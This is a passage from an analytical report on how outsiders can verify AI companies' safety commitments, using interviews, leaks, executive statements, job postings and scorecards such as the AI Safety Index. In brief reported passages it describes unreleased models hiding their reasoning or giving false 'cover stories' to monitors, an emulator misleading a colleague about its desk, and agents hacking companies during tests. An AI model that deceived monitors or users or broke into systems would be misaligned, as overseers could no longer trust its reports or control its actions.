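Ghori had been recruiting for his team shortly before he left, so he had a reason to make the project sound advanced. That weakens the claim about speed, but it casts much less doubt on the story of the organisation chart, which makes xAI look rather disorganised.

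His account is weakest on dates. "Right now" refers to the day of the recording, which may be well before publication, and he did not say when the tests started. The outlets that covered the interview count as only one source. Their quotations differ slightly in wording, and the desk story comes from a little-known site. An investigator should listen to the recording before relying on the quotations or the desk story, and save a copy in case the host takes it down.

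### What xAI had promised about internal use

Most of xAI's December 2025 framework is about what customers might do with its models, but one sentence covers the company's own use: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." xAI did not promise to publish the review or to tell anyone about the rollout.

Ghori's account doesn't show that xAI broke this promise. He said that the company was testing "some" emulators and that the rollout would go "slowly at first and then very quickly", which sounds like a stage before extensive use. The framework doesn't define "extensive", so a critic could argue that agents listed on the organisation chart were already in extensive use. The verdict is "not decidable", and agreeing on a definition wouldn't change it, because xAI has not said publicly whether it reviewed the emulators.

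By the time of the interview, Ghori's team had spent four months working on the emulators in what it called a war room. Some of the testing may therefore have taken place before the December framework existed, and the August 2025 version would govern any that did.

The desk story is also relevant to a clause in the December framework, where xAI writes that it directly instructs its models "to not deceive or deliberately mislead the user". An AI that invites a colleague to a desk it doesn't have is misleading him, if he counts as a user. However, xAI promised only to give the instruction, and a model can disobey. xAI kept its promise if the emulator had the instruction and ignored it, but probably broke it if the company left the instruction out so that the emulator could pass as a person. A second-hand anecdote is far too little evidence for an accusation, but it would be worth asking xAI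 whether the emulator had the instruction.

Ghori's remarks reveal a form of internal deployment that xAI does not appear to have announced and had not promised to announce.

In June 2026 xAI replaced the framework without publishing an account of the changes, and removed the sentence about internal use. The new version promises more generally that xAI will proceed with "the use of the model" only if it finds the risks acceptable. On a natural reading this includes use by xAI's own staff, and there is no exemption for small rollouts. But the new version doesn't mention oversight evasion in internal use or require a review at any particular stage of an internal rollout, so a remark like Ghori's would now be even harder to compare with the policy. The emulators may not have lasted until June, since Fortune (2026) wrote in March that xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard after the project's leader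 left.

### Private messages on a conference screen

Microsoft accidentally disclosed more in May 2025 at Build, its annual developer conference. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Head of AI Security Accidentally Reveals Walmart’s Private AI Plans* describes how two former Microsoft engineers interrupted a session on AI security to protest the company's ties with Israel. The livestream went silent and the cameras turned away from the protest. Afterwards the speaker, Neta Haiby, then Microsoft's head of AI security, accidentally shared a screen showing private messages about Walmart, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is WAY ahead of Google with AI security*.

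The messages concerned Walmart's plans to use two Microsoft products, Entra Web and AI Gateway. Leigh Samons, a Microsoft cloud architect, wrote that Walmart was ready for them but that one of its own tools, MyAssistant, needed more safeguards. *Build 2025 Chaos* (Immad, 2025) reports that the message called the tool "overly powerful". DevX's *Walmart AI plans leaked at Microsoft conference* explains that MyAssistant combines Walmart's data with language models accessed through Microsoft's cloud.

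A message like this has a great advantage over an interview as evidence because the writer was talking to colleagues and had no public audience to impress. Samons also seems to have known the project directly, and the audience saw the message itself rather than someone's recollection of it.

But the message has little to do with the severe risks that safety frameworks cover. "Overly powerful" could mean that MyAssistant had access to too much company data or could take actions it shouldn't, either of which would be an ordinary security problem for a retailer. The tool belonged to Walmart, and the message contains no evidence that Microsoft had broken a commitment about its own models.

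The case is more useful for showing how much customers' deployments depend on private conversations. A developer's staff may know long before anyone else that a customer's tool needs tighter limits, and public documents may never mention it. There is also reason to use such material sparingly, since Walmart had not chosen to publish its plans and repeating them does not test a developer's safety claims.

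### Executives' figures for AI-written code

Executives disclose internal use more deliberately. On Alphabet's earnings call in October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. This is good evidence that Google was using AI heavily in its own engineering, because the remark is specific, dated and transcribed, and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

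Pichai's figure may also be sales talk, since Google sells AI coding tools and he had a reason to choose an impressive way of counting. The figure doesn't show which models wrote the code, whether any were unreleased, or how much of the code was routine text that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool. A commitment about internal deployment usually depends on which models were used or whether they were unreleased.

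Nor does a share of code translate easily into a speed of research, which is what DeepMind's threshold for AI research concerns. Suppose that writing code takes up a fraction *c* of the time in a research project. AI takes over a fraction *f* of that work and does it instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − c × f)

Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30% of a project's time. If AI does a quarter of the coding, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − 0.075), or about 1.08. If AI does 90% of the coding, the speed-up is still only about 1.37, well short of the doubling that DeepMind gave as an example until September 2025. The formula leaves out any help AI gives with ideas or analysis, as well as the time engineers spend checking its code. But it shows why a figure of 90% can't by itself establish that a developer has crossed a threshold of that kind.

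A figure published regularly, with a fixed definition, would be more useful. In its December 2025 framework, xAI said it "may publish" the share of code or of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that its models generate. That wording didn't commit xAI to publishing the figure, and the June 2026 version doesn't mention it.

Executives sometimes reveal more when they address their own staff. In January 2026 the reporter Kylie Robison published an internal message from Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI, after Anthropic cut off xAI's access to its models. Wu warned of "a hit on productivity" and wrote that AI was now critical to the company's own work, IBTimes UK reports. He had no sales motive, and the message was mildly embarrassing because it showed that xAI's engineers had been relying on a competitor.

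The message also makes one of Ghori's claims harder to interpret. Until that week, xAI's staff had been using Anthropic's models through Cursor, a coding tool. In the remarks quoted in the news stories, Ghori did not specify which model powered the 20 agents rebuilding xAI's software. If some of them ran on Claude, those agents were evidence of heavy internal use of AI, but not of internal deployment of an xAI model. xAI's framework covers only its own models.

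### Anonymous insiders and named outsiders

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

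Axios used a large number of sources. The reporter presumably knows who they are, but readers can't tell how many had worked with the models themselves and how many were repeating what a colleague had told them. Axios describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of the people it spoke to were outside both companies. Some of those with direct knowledge also feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gave them a reason to speak and perhaps a reason to stress the worst results. The article gives no date or version for the models that were hard to control, so a checker can't match the claim with a clause in a framework.

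The companies' replies are on the record, and in some ways they are better evidence. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither reply, as Axios printed it, denies that the companies have much stronger models in-house, though that doesn't confirm that they do. The delay in training is a specific event that outsiders can ask about and look for in Anthropic's next risk report.

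A speaker who gives their name may still lack first-hand knowledge. At a briefing in Washington in September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, *We can't trust them completely*, 2026). Chan had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, so he may be well informed. But he does not work at either company, and he did not cite a specific case.

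His claim is credible mainly because the companies have admitted parts of it. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. But both admissions are about particular tests and don't show that either company routinely works this way.

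Staff who speak under their own names usually offer opinions instead of facts about a particular model. In September 2026, Anthropic's alignment lead posted on X that the speed of development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The post usefully supports Axios's description of the mood, and it came from someone in a position to know, but it doesn't help anyone check whether Anthropic kept a commitment.

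### Who stays silent

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

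Both accounts could be partly right, since a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule against people who are also its critics. To judge between them, an outsider would need the rule, the messages to METR and some idea of how OpenAI treats other staff who break it, none of which is public.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious whichever account is correct. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They have an interest in that conclusion, and nobody has measured the effect. About six weeks later, Axios still found more than two dozen people willing to talk, though not all worked at OpenAI. Perhaps such cases mainly make staff speak anonymously, which leaves outsiders with more alarming claims and fewer that they can check.

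Even harmless remarks can get staff into trouble. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, who worked on xAI's data team, posted a personal ranking of AI models for coding that included Grok 3, which xAI had not yet released. Musk had already talked about the model in public, but xAI told De Kraker to delete the post, and he resigned. Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird" that an xAI engineer was forced to resign* covers the dispute. A colleague would reasonably conclude that it was safer not to mention unreleased models at all.

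Another former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, has sued the company. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports Kim's allegation that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns about Grok to the company's leaders. In its August 2025 framework, and again in December, xAI promised that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework, "with protections from retaliation". Kim says he complained to supervisors that the company was neglecting safety, so it isn't clear that the promise covered his complaints.

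The law protects some reports by staff, but mostly ones the public will not see. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The Act gives them no similar protection if they disclose the same information on a podcast.

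The staff whom outsiders hear from are an unrepresentative sample. They include enthusiasts who are recruiting, people who have left and people who are suing. Someone who works on an unreleased model and wants to keep the job often knows the most but has good reasons to say nothing. If staff publicly mention one in ten undisclosed internal deployments, which may be an overestimate, a search of their statements would miss the other nine. Finding nothing in a company's talks and posts is therefore very weak evidence that no such deployment exists.

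## What job postings can and cannot show

Even a company that discourages its staff from talking about unreleased work has to describe some of it publicly when it hires. Job postings have dates, anyone can save them, and the company has a reason to make them fairly accurate, because misleading ones attract the wrong applicants. But a posting describes work the company wants someone to do, while most safety commitments are about what the company already does.

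### Epoch AI's study

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, analyses by type of work the roles that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind had open in early March 2026. The largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI was "go-to-market", which covers sales and related jobs, including engineers who help customers adopt AI.

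| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Of which, helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Go-to-market without those roles | 12% | 20% | 7% | 11% |
| Research | Not given | 12% | Not given | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson name their categories but don't give the rules they used to sort roles into them. Those rules can change the results substantially. If "Forward Deployed Engineers" count as engineers instead of sales staff, OpenAI's go-to-market share falls from 28% to 11%, though it has still risen over the year (see the table's third row, which is the first row minus the second). *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article whose writer used Claude Code to classify postings, puts sales at about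 40% of roles at both companies. The two counts have different dates, which may explain some of the gap, but different sorting could also explain it.

The research shares are for March 2026 only, so they don't show that research hiring has fallen. Even a falling share wouldn't show that, because the number of research jobs can grow while their share shrinks. A small share can also mean dozens of jobs. OpenAI's 21 open roles for designing its own chips were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 open roles. Research made up 7% of those, or about 50. The study has no separate figure for safety roles.

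Denain and Hutcheson think postings are most informative about new products. OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device. One was for a camera software engineer to work on a battery-powered portable product, another for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. They inferred from these ads that the device would be portable and have a camera and its own AI chip. Two other roles in Singapore suggested that OpenAI was moving towards manufacturing. The inference about the device is fairly strong because several ads for different specialists fit the same product.

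A posting can also reveal what a company already does, if the new employee will work on an existing system. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) describes an ad in which ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its main system for running language models, using software made specifically for Nvidia chips. The paper calls this a "smoking gun" that ByteDance still uses Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance ad gave priority to applicants who knew Chinese-made chips, which shows only that the company was interested in those chips. Neither ad indicates how many chips of either kind ByteDance has. Similarly, an ad for safety work may show that a monitoring system exists without showing how much of the company's AI use it covers.

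### From a posting to a hire

Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings describe the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff. Twenty open roles could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet. A single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none.

Research on the wider job market confirms that many postings lead to no hire, though estimates vary widely. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found that fewer than half of US postings now result in a hire. According to Entrepreneur's *‘More Soul-Crushing Than Ever’*, the hiring platform Greenhouse classed around 20% of the postings on its own system as "ghost jobs", which nobody is going to get. JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* cites Hunter Ng, who analysed 270,000 interview reviews and put the share as high as 21%, with the highest rates in specialised sectors and at employers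 with 1,001 to 5,000 staff.

OpenAI was in that size range in March 2026. Evans (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company planned to grow from 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of the year. However, the plan suggests that unfilled postings are not the main problem with counting OpenAI's ads. To add 3,500 people in nine months from about 700 open roles at a time, OpenAI would have to fill the whole list five times. If the plan was realistic, many of its listings must lead to several hires or fill quickly.

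A job that goes unfilled isn't necessarily fake. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that some searches take a long time, some employers already have an internal candidate in mind, and recruiters forget to remove old ads. HR Dive also lists budget freezes and ads that companies leave up to collect candidates for later. It reports a 48% gap between openings and hires in the information sector, but that figure compares totals and doesn't track individual postings.

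Job postings are more reliable in bulk. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a large commercial database of postings on the grounds that it represents US labour demand well, particularly for highly skilled jobs. Errors in individual ads matter less when researchers compare thousands of them, but someone checking a safety commitment often has only one ad.

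Several ads for the same project are better evidence than one, though less so than the number suggests. Suppose each of OpenAI's 15 device roles had an even chance of going unfilled, independently of the others. The chance that OpenAI would fill none of them is then:

0.5¹⁵ ≈ 0.00003

The 15 roles are not independent, because OpenAI would probably withdraw them all at once if it cancelled the device. A cluster of ads is therefore good evidence of what a company intended when it posted them, but weaker evidence that it followed through.

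A lack of ads is even weaker evidence. *Three AI Labs* infers companies' safety priorities partly from jobs they did not advertise. But *Method & limitations*, the notes to a small study of 69 advertised roles, points out that companies often fill senior posts through personal contacts without advertising them. A parent company may also do the hiring. DeepMind, for example, advertises few sales jobs because Google's sales staff already sell its models. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles at xAI for people who label or produce training data, and no dedicated roles of this kind at the other three companies, which tend to outsource the work or hire for it less visibly.

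### Setting a posting against a promise

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, also promises in its framework dated 3 February, "We continuously monitor our staff's use of frontier models for signs of sabotage." On 15 June, Tarn advertises for an engineer to "build our first continuous monitoring system for internal AI agents".

Taken literally, the ad means that Tarn had no such system in June and had been breaking its promise for more than four months. There are several innocent explanations:

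- Tarn already monitors its agents with another company's software and wants to replace it with a system of its own.
- Tarn monitors ordinary use of its models and is about to introduce agents, so it needs to expand the system.
- Staff review the logs by hand around the clock, and Tarn wants to automate the work.
- The engineer who built the first system has left, and the recruiter reused the old ad.
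- The recruiter wrote "first" to attract ambitious applicants and had never read the framework.

The second explanation works only if Tarn's staff were not yet using agents. If they were using agents that nobody monitored, Tarn broke its promise even though it had a system for everything else.

The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much the ad should change an investigator's mind. The numbers here are invented. Say the investigator initially thinks there is a one in five chance that Tarn has no monitoring, which is odds of 1 to 4. Say also that 20% of developers without monitoring would publish an ad like this, compared with 4% of developers that have it. Then:

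likelihood ratio = 0.20 / 0.04 = 5

new odds = 1/4 × 5 = 5/4, or a probability of about 56%

The suspicion is now slightly more likely than not to be right, which justifies asking Tarn about it but not accusing Tarn of a breach. If the ad had asked only for "a monitoring engineer", the ratio might be 1.5, because developers with monitoring systems need such engineers too. That would raise the probability from 20% to only about 27%. The original ad is stronger evidence mainly because it says "first", the word a recruiter is most likely to have used loosely.

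The verdict is "not decidable", but the ad helps the investigator ask Tarn better questions, such as what monitoring it had on 3 February, which uses that monitoring covered, and what the new system would replace. If Tarn says the new system will replace a commercial product, the investigator can ask when Tarn started using that product.

An ad can also help to date a new effort. Tarn's ad shows that by 15 June Tarn had decided to spend money on this work and still needed someone to do it. That could help to check a later claim by Tarn that its monitoring is "long-standing". An ad might also have revealed OpenAI's plan to monitor its staff's use of models before the GPT-5.3-Codex system card did, but it could not have shown when the monitoring started.

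Companies edit and remove job ads without notice, so an ad's date is reliable only if somebody recorded it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. For other developers, an investigator needs to save the page. Earlier copies are also useful because an ad that has been up since January, before Tarn adopted its framework, is much less suspicious than one Tarn wrote in June.

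Real safety ads are usually less revealing than Tarn's. In March 2026 Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, at a salary of $245,000 to $285,000, according to Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026). The ad could have been for Anthropic's first person in this work or for an addition to an existing team. A spokesperson told Axios in July that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its models before release (*Help wanted*, 2026). That general statement about hiring doesn't establish who, if anyone, was doing this work in March.

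Sometimes the public learns whether a company filled a job it posted. *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had hired someone from Anthropic for a safety job listed at that salary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the appointment. An announcement like this confirms that the vacancy was real and that the company filled it, but it doesn't show what the new employee went on to achieve.

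### Counting safety staff

Critics also count the people who already work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column of 18 March, made what it called a "rough estimate" of how AI companies are staffed and concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the figures as roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI:

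373 / 11,000 = 3.4%

Mentat notes that Olson hasn't disclosed the counting method and that the column doesn't define a safety role. A count could include any or all of alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, moderation of harmful use, and policy work. The combined percentage also hides large differences between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three.

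A narrower definition gives far smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only technical safety researchers and found 15 at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Its figure for OpenAI is less than a tenth of the 200 that Mentat gives. OpenAI grew between the two counts, but growth is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Its counts may also be too low, because its author estimated some teams' sizes from their published research and acknowledged that this could miss people. The analysis listed 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but someone who works there put the number at about 18.

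Job titles don't reliably show who works on severe risks. Anthropic's expert on chemical weapons would have the title "policy manager", and the engineer who builds Tarn's monitoring might be a "software engineer, infrastructure". A count of titles containing "safety" would miss both, and it could include people whose work has little to do with severe risks, such as staff who moderate offensive images.

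The percentage of employees who work on safety also depends on total headcount, which changes quickly. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff among 4,500 employees, their share was 4.4%. If it grew to 8,000 employees and still had 200 safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5%.

Counts of job ads and publications are also imperfect measures of safety effort. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant ads at OpenAI over a year and more at Google DeepMind, but the 80,000 Hours job board lists only roles that its staff judge useful for reducing the largest risks. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of the companies' publications, which can fall just because other teams publish more.

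Even an exact headcount would rarely show whether a company kept a commitment, because in their frameworks companies generally promise to do certain work, not to assign a certain number of people to it. Olson's figures support an argument that companies spend too little on safety, but showing that a company broke a promise would require evidence that it didn't do some of the work it promised.

### Hiring people to describe safety work

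Some safety-related jobs are in communications. In August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Marketing Brew reported that OpenAI had posted several jobs explaining its safety efforts to the public. One was a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on its Intelligence and Investigations team, who would help produce accounts of what the company's safety work had achieved. OpenAI also wanted someone to decide how to present its technical safety work to outsiders, including "exercising judgment about which details matter".

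Marketing Brew found similar job ads at other companies. Anthropic had looked for someone to tell business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI", and Cohere wanted a manager to prepare messages on sensitive policy questions, including security. None of the three companies responded to Marketing Brew's requests for comment.

These ads don't show that the companies intend to mislead anyone. Safety research is hard to explain, and OpenAI also asked in its ad for help conveying "the uncertainties that remain". But the people in these jobs will help choose what appears in the documents that outsiders use to check the companies' promises. A headcount based on job descriptions might also include them as safety staff, though they describe safeguards rather than build or test them. OpenAI's ad for the narrative lead is no longer online, perhaps only because the company filled the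 job.

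## Scorecards built from public disclosures

Someone who checks one job ad or system card at a time can examine only a few promises. Scorecards cover dozens of promises by many companies, so readers can compare the companies, but each promise gets much less attention.

To build a scorecard, researchers turn each promise into indicators, which are usually questions with a yes-or-no answer. They search public documents for evidence, award a point for each "yes", and calculate:

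score = points awarded / number of indicators

Before adding up scores, researchers have to make difficult choices about how much evidence earns a point and how to handle a promise that doesn't apply to a company or that the company has published nothing about. A yes-or-no score also conveys little about uncertainty, since a zero can mean that the company broke the promise, that the wording was ambiguous, or that nobody outside the company can check.

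### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments:

- testing models by attacking them (red-teaming)
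- sharing information about risks with governments and each other
- securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- reporting publicly on what models can do and how safe they are
- researching risks to society
- using AI to address society's greatest challenges

Wang and colleagues took 30 indicators from the wording of these commitments. Model weight security has three indicators, because the companies had promised to store the weights securely, run an insider threat detection program, and give access only to staff who need it. Public reporting has seven, so it counts more than twice as much as security. If every commitment counted equally, the average score would be about four percentage points lower.

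The researchers accepted only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They collected each company's main policies, model cards and blog posts, then ran a standard query through Perplexity, an AI search tool, for every combination of company and indicator, and read the pages it found. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

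Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. That is less impressive than it sounds. About half of the final scores are ones, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The formula that Zhu used for agreement between coders then gives roughly:

α = 1 − 0.244 / 0.50 = 0.51

This is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The whole group discussed every disagreement before settling the final scores. Those scores should therefore be more reliable than the first ones, but nobody has measured by how much. Wang and colleagues blame many of the disagreements on vague wording in the commitments.

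### The results

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 39% for the other ten companies.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Membership of the Forum earned each company one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Two points out of 30 are worth about seven percentage points, and the gap is 35 percentage points.

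Some points were much harder to earn than others. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues did not give OpenAI the point because the fund's description covered what AI can do and not its nature, limitations or impact. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

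The researchers also awarded points for commitments that didn't apply to a company. The highest-scoring commitment was marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but eight companies got full marks for it because their flagship models don't produce audio or images. Palantir, which mainly sells data software, earned 14 points in the detailed scores, seven of them for commitments that the researchers judged irrelevant to it. On the other 23 indicators it earned seven points, or 30%, instead of the 47% in the table.

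### What a zero means

The lowest-scoring commitment was securing model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Because the scores are based on public disclosures, a zero doesn't show that a company left its weights unprotected.

The detailed scores differ slightly because Palantir gets all three points by default. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Leaving Palantir out would be more sensible, and gives 8 points out of 45, or 18%.

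Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, so readers can see what the ten companies' 30 zeros represent. In 16 cases the reason is simply that the researchers found no relevant evidence. Most of the rest concern companies that had published something related but not specific enough:

- IBM sells security services of this kind to clients, but did not clearly disclose that it used them when training its own models.
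- Cohere said that only authorised employees could reach its cloud infrastructure, but did not mention weights.
- Meta said it intended to detect insider threats, but gave no evidence that it had started.

The closest thing to evidence of a missing practice is that Inflection restricted access to data and code "but not model weights specifically". Even that may reflect an omission in Inflection's documents rather than a gap in its security.

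A simple model shows how little the average reveals. Let *p* be the share of the promised practices that companies actually have in place, and *d* the chance that a company with a practice publishes enough about it to earn the point. If no company claims a practice it lacks, then:

score = p × d

If the score is 17%, then *p*, the share of security practices companies follow, is 17% if they disclose everything they do, 34% if they disclose half of it, and 85% if they disclose a fifth. The study has no estimate of *d*, the share they disclose, so its result fits both an industry with poor security and one with good security that companies mostly don't disclose.

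The same reasoning shows when a zero is informative. A company without a practice always scores zero, and a company with it scores zero with probability 1 − *d*. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

likelihood ratio of a zero = 1 / (1 − d)

If *d* is 0.2, the ratio is 1.25, and a zero should hardly change anyone's mind. If *d* is 0.9, the ratio is 10. For insider-threat programs, *d* is probably close to 0.2, because companies have good reasons to keep them quiet. For bounties for reporting flaws, it should be closer to 0.9, since bounties work better when more people know about them. Eight companies scored zero for the commitment on outside reporting, and those zeros are more worrying than the ones for weights. Even so, Cohere had an invitation-only bounty program but published too little about it to earn the point.

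Earning a point also doesn't show that a safeguard works. Anthropic earned one because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider-risk program, which is evidence that the program existed but not that it would catch anyone.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep promises without publishing evidence that they did, and that full openness about security could weaken it. They think scoring on public evidence is still fair, because the companies made their promises publicly and decide for themselves what to publish. They point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators for model weights, so the others could probably say more without revealing much. That argument seems right for basic facts, such as whether a program exists.

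Their main recommendation is that companies should disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form that others can verify. For example, each company could publish a report six months after signing, listing what it had done about each commitment. They also want each commitment to define what counts as enough evidence, and to apply only to companies for which it makes sense. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions.

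Such reports would make scores of zero much more informative, because a company that left out a required item could no longer say that nobody had asked for it. Verifying what companies report is harder. A company can publish the methods and results of a red-teaming exercise, but the details that would convince an expert that its model weights are secure might also help a thief, so an outside auditor would probably have to inspect them in private and publish a conclusion.

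### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade companies instead of adding up points. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June, including company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied. This was the first edition of the index for which xAI did not reply.

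Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged them within each domain, and averaged the domain scores for an overall grade.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered survey |
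|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- | No |
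| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | No |

(The other two domains are current harms, and governance and accountability. The index also gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage, but 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

The experts can consider things a yes-or-no indicator would miss, such as whether a company's conduct matches its policy. But a reader can't reproduce their grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that all the experts thought the company was mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. The grades can also go out of date quickly, for example when a company issues a new version of its policy, as Anthropic did on 8 July.

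Some indicators have little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company could do badly on both and still fully follow its safety framework. Because the experts choose their own weights, nobody can tell how much these indicators affected the grades.

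The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice when public information is lacking, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It does not score the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough about it. Wang and colleagues found the same lack of disclosure and gave zeros. Leaving the topic out avoids treating non-disclosure as failure, but companies then lose no points for withholding information.

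### What the survey added

The survey produced information missing from the companies' frameworks, including how far each company said it had implemented its own. Google DeepMind answered that every policy, process and safeguard its framework required was "fully implemented and operational". Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented". The question invited them to list what was missing, but neither did so in the published answers. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", more than a year after it published the framework then in force.

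OpenAI didn't specify which parts were unfinished or whether any model had yet triggered them, so its answer doesn't show that it broke a commitment. But the admission is useful and could prompt a precise question about each clause. Google DeepMind's answer is bolder, and California's ban on materially false statements may well apply to it.

Google DeepMind also disclosed that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card summary did not mention them. The index prints the same answer under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake. The changes may not have mattered, but nobody comparing the card with the policy would have known that the released model differed from the tested one.

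Each of the survey's three questions on internal deployment got only two answers, one of them from OpenAI. OpenAI said that outside safety tests of its model finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams already had the model for normal use. The experts concluded that companies leave this period largely unassessed, and the index recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it starts. OpenAI's framework contains no general promise of outside testing before internal use, so the answer doesn't reveal a breach, though critics may dislike the practice.

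The other company that answered said its outside tests had come first, but the index's summary wrongly describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order. OpenAI therefore drew criticism for a candid answer, while companies that left the question blank did not. If that happens often, companies will learn to leave awkward questions blank.

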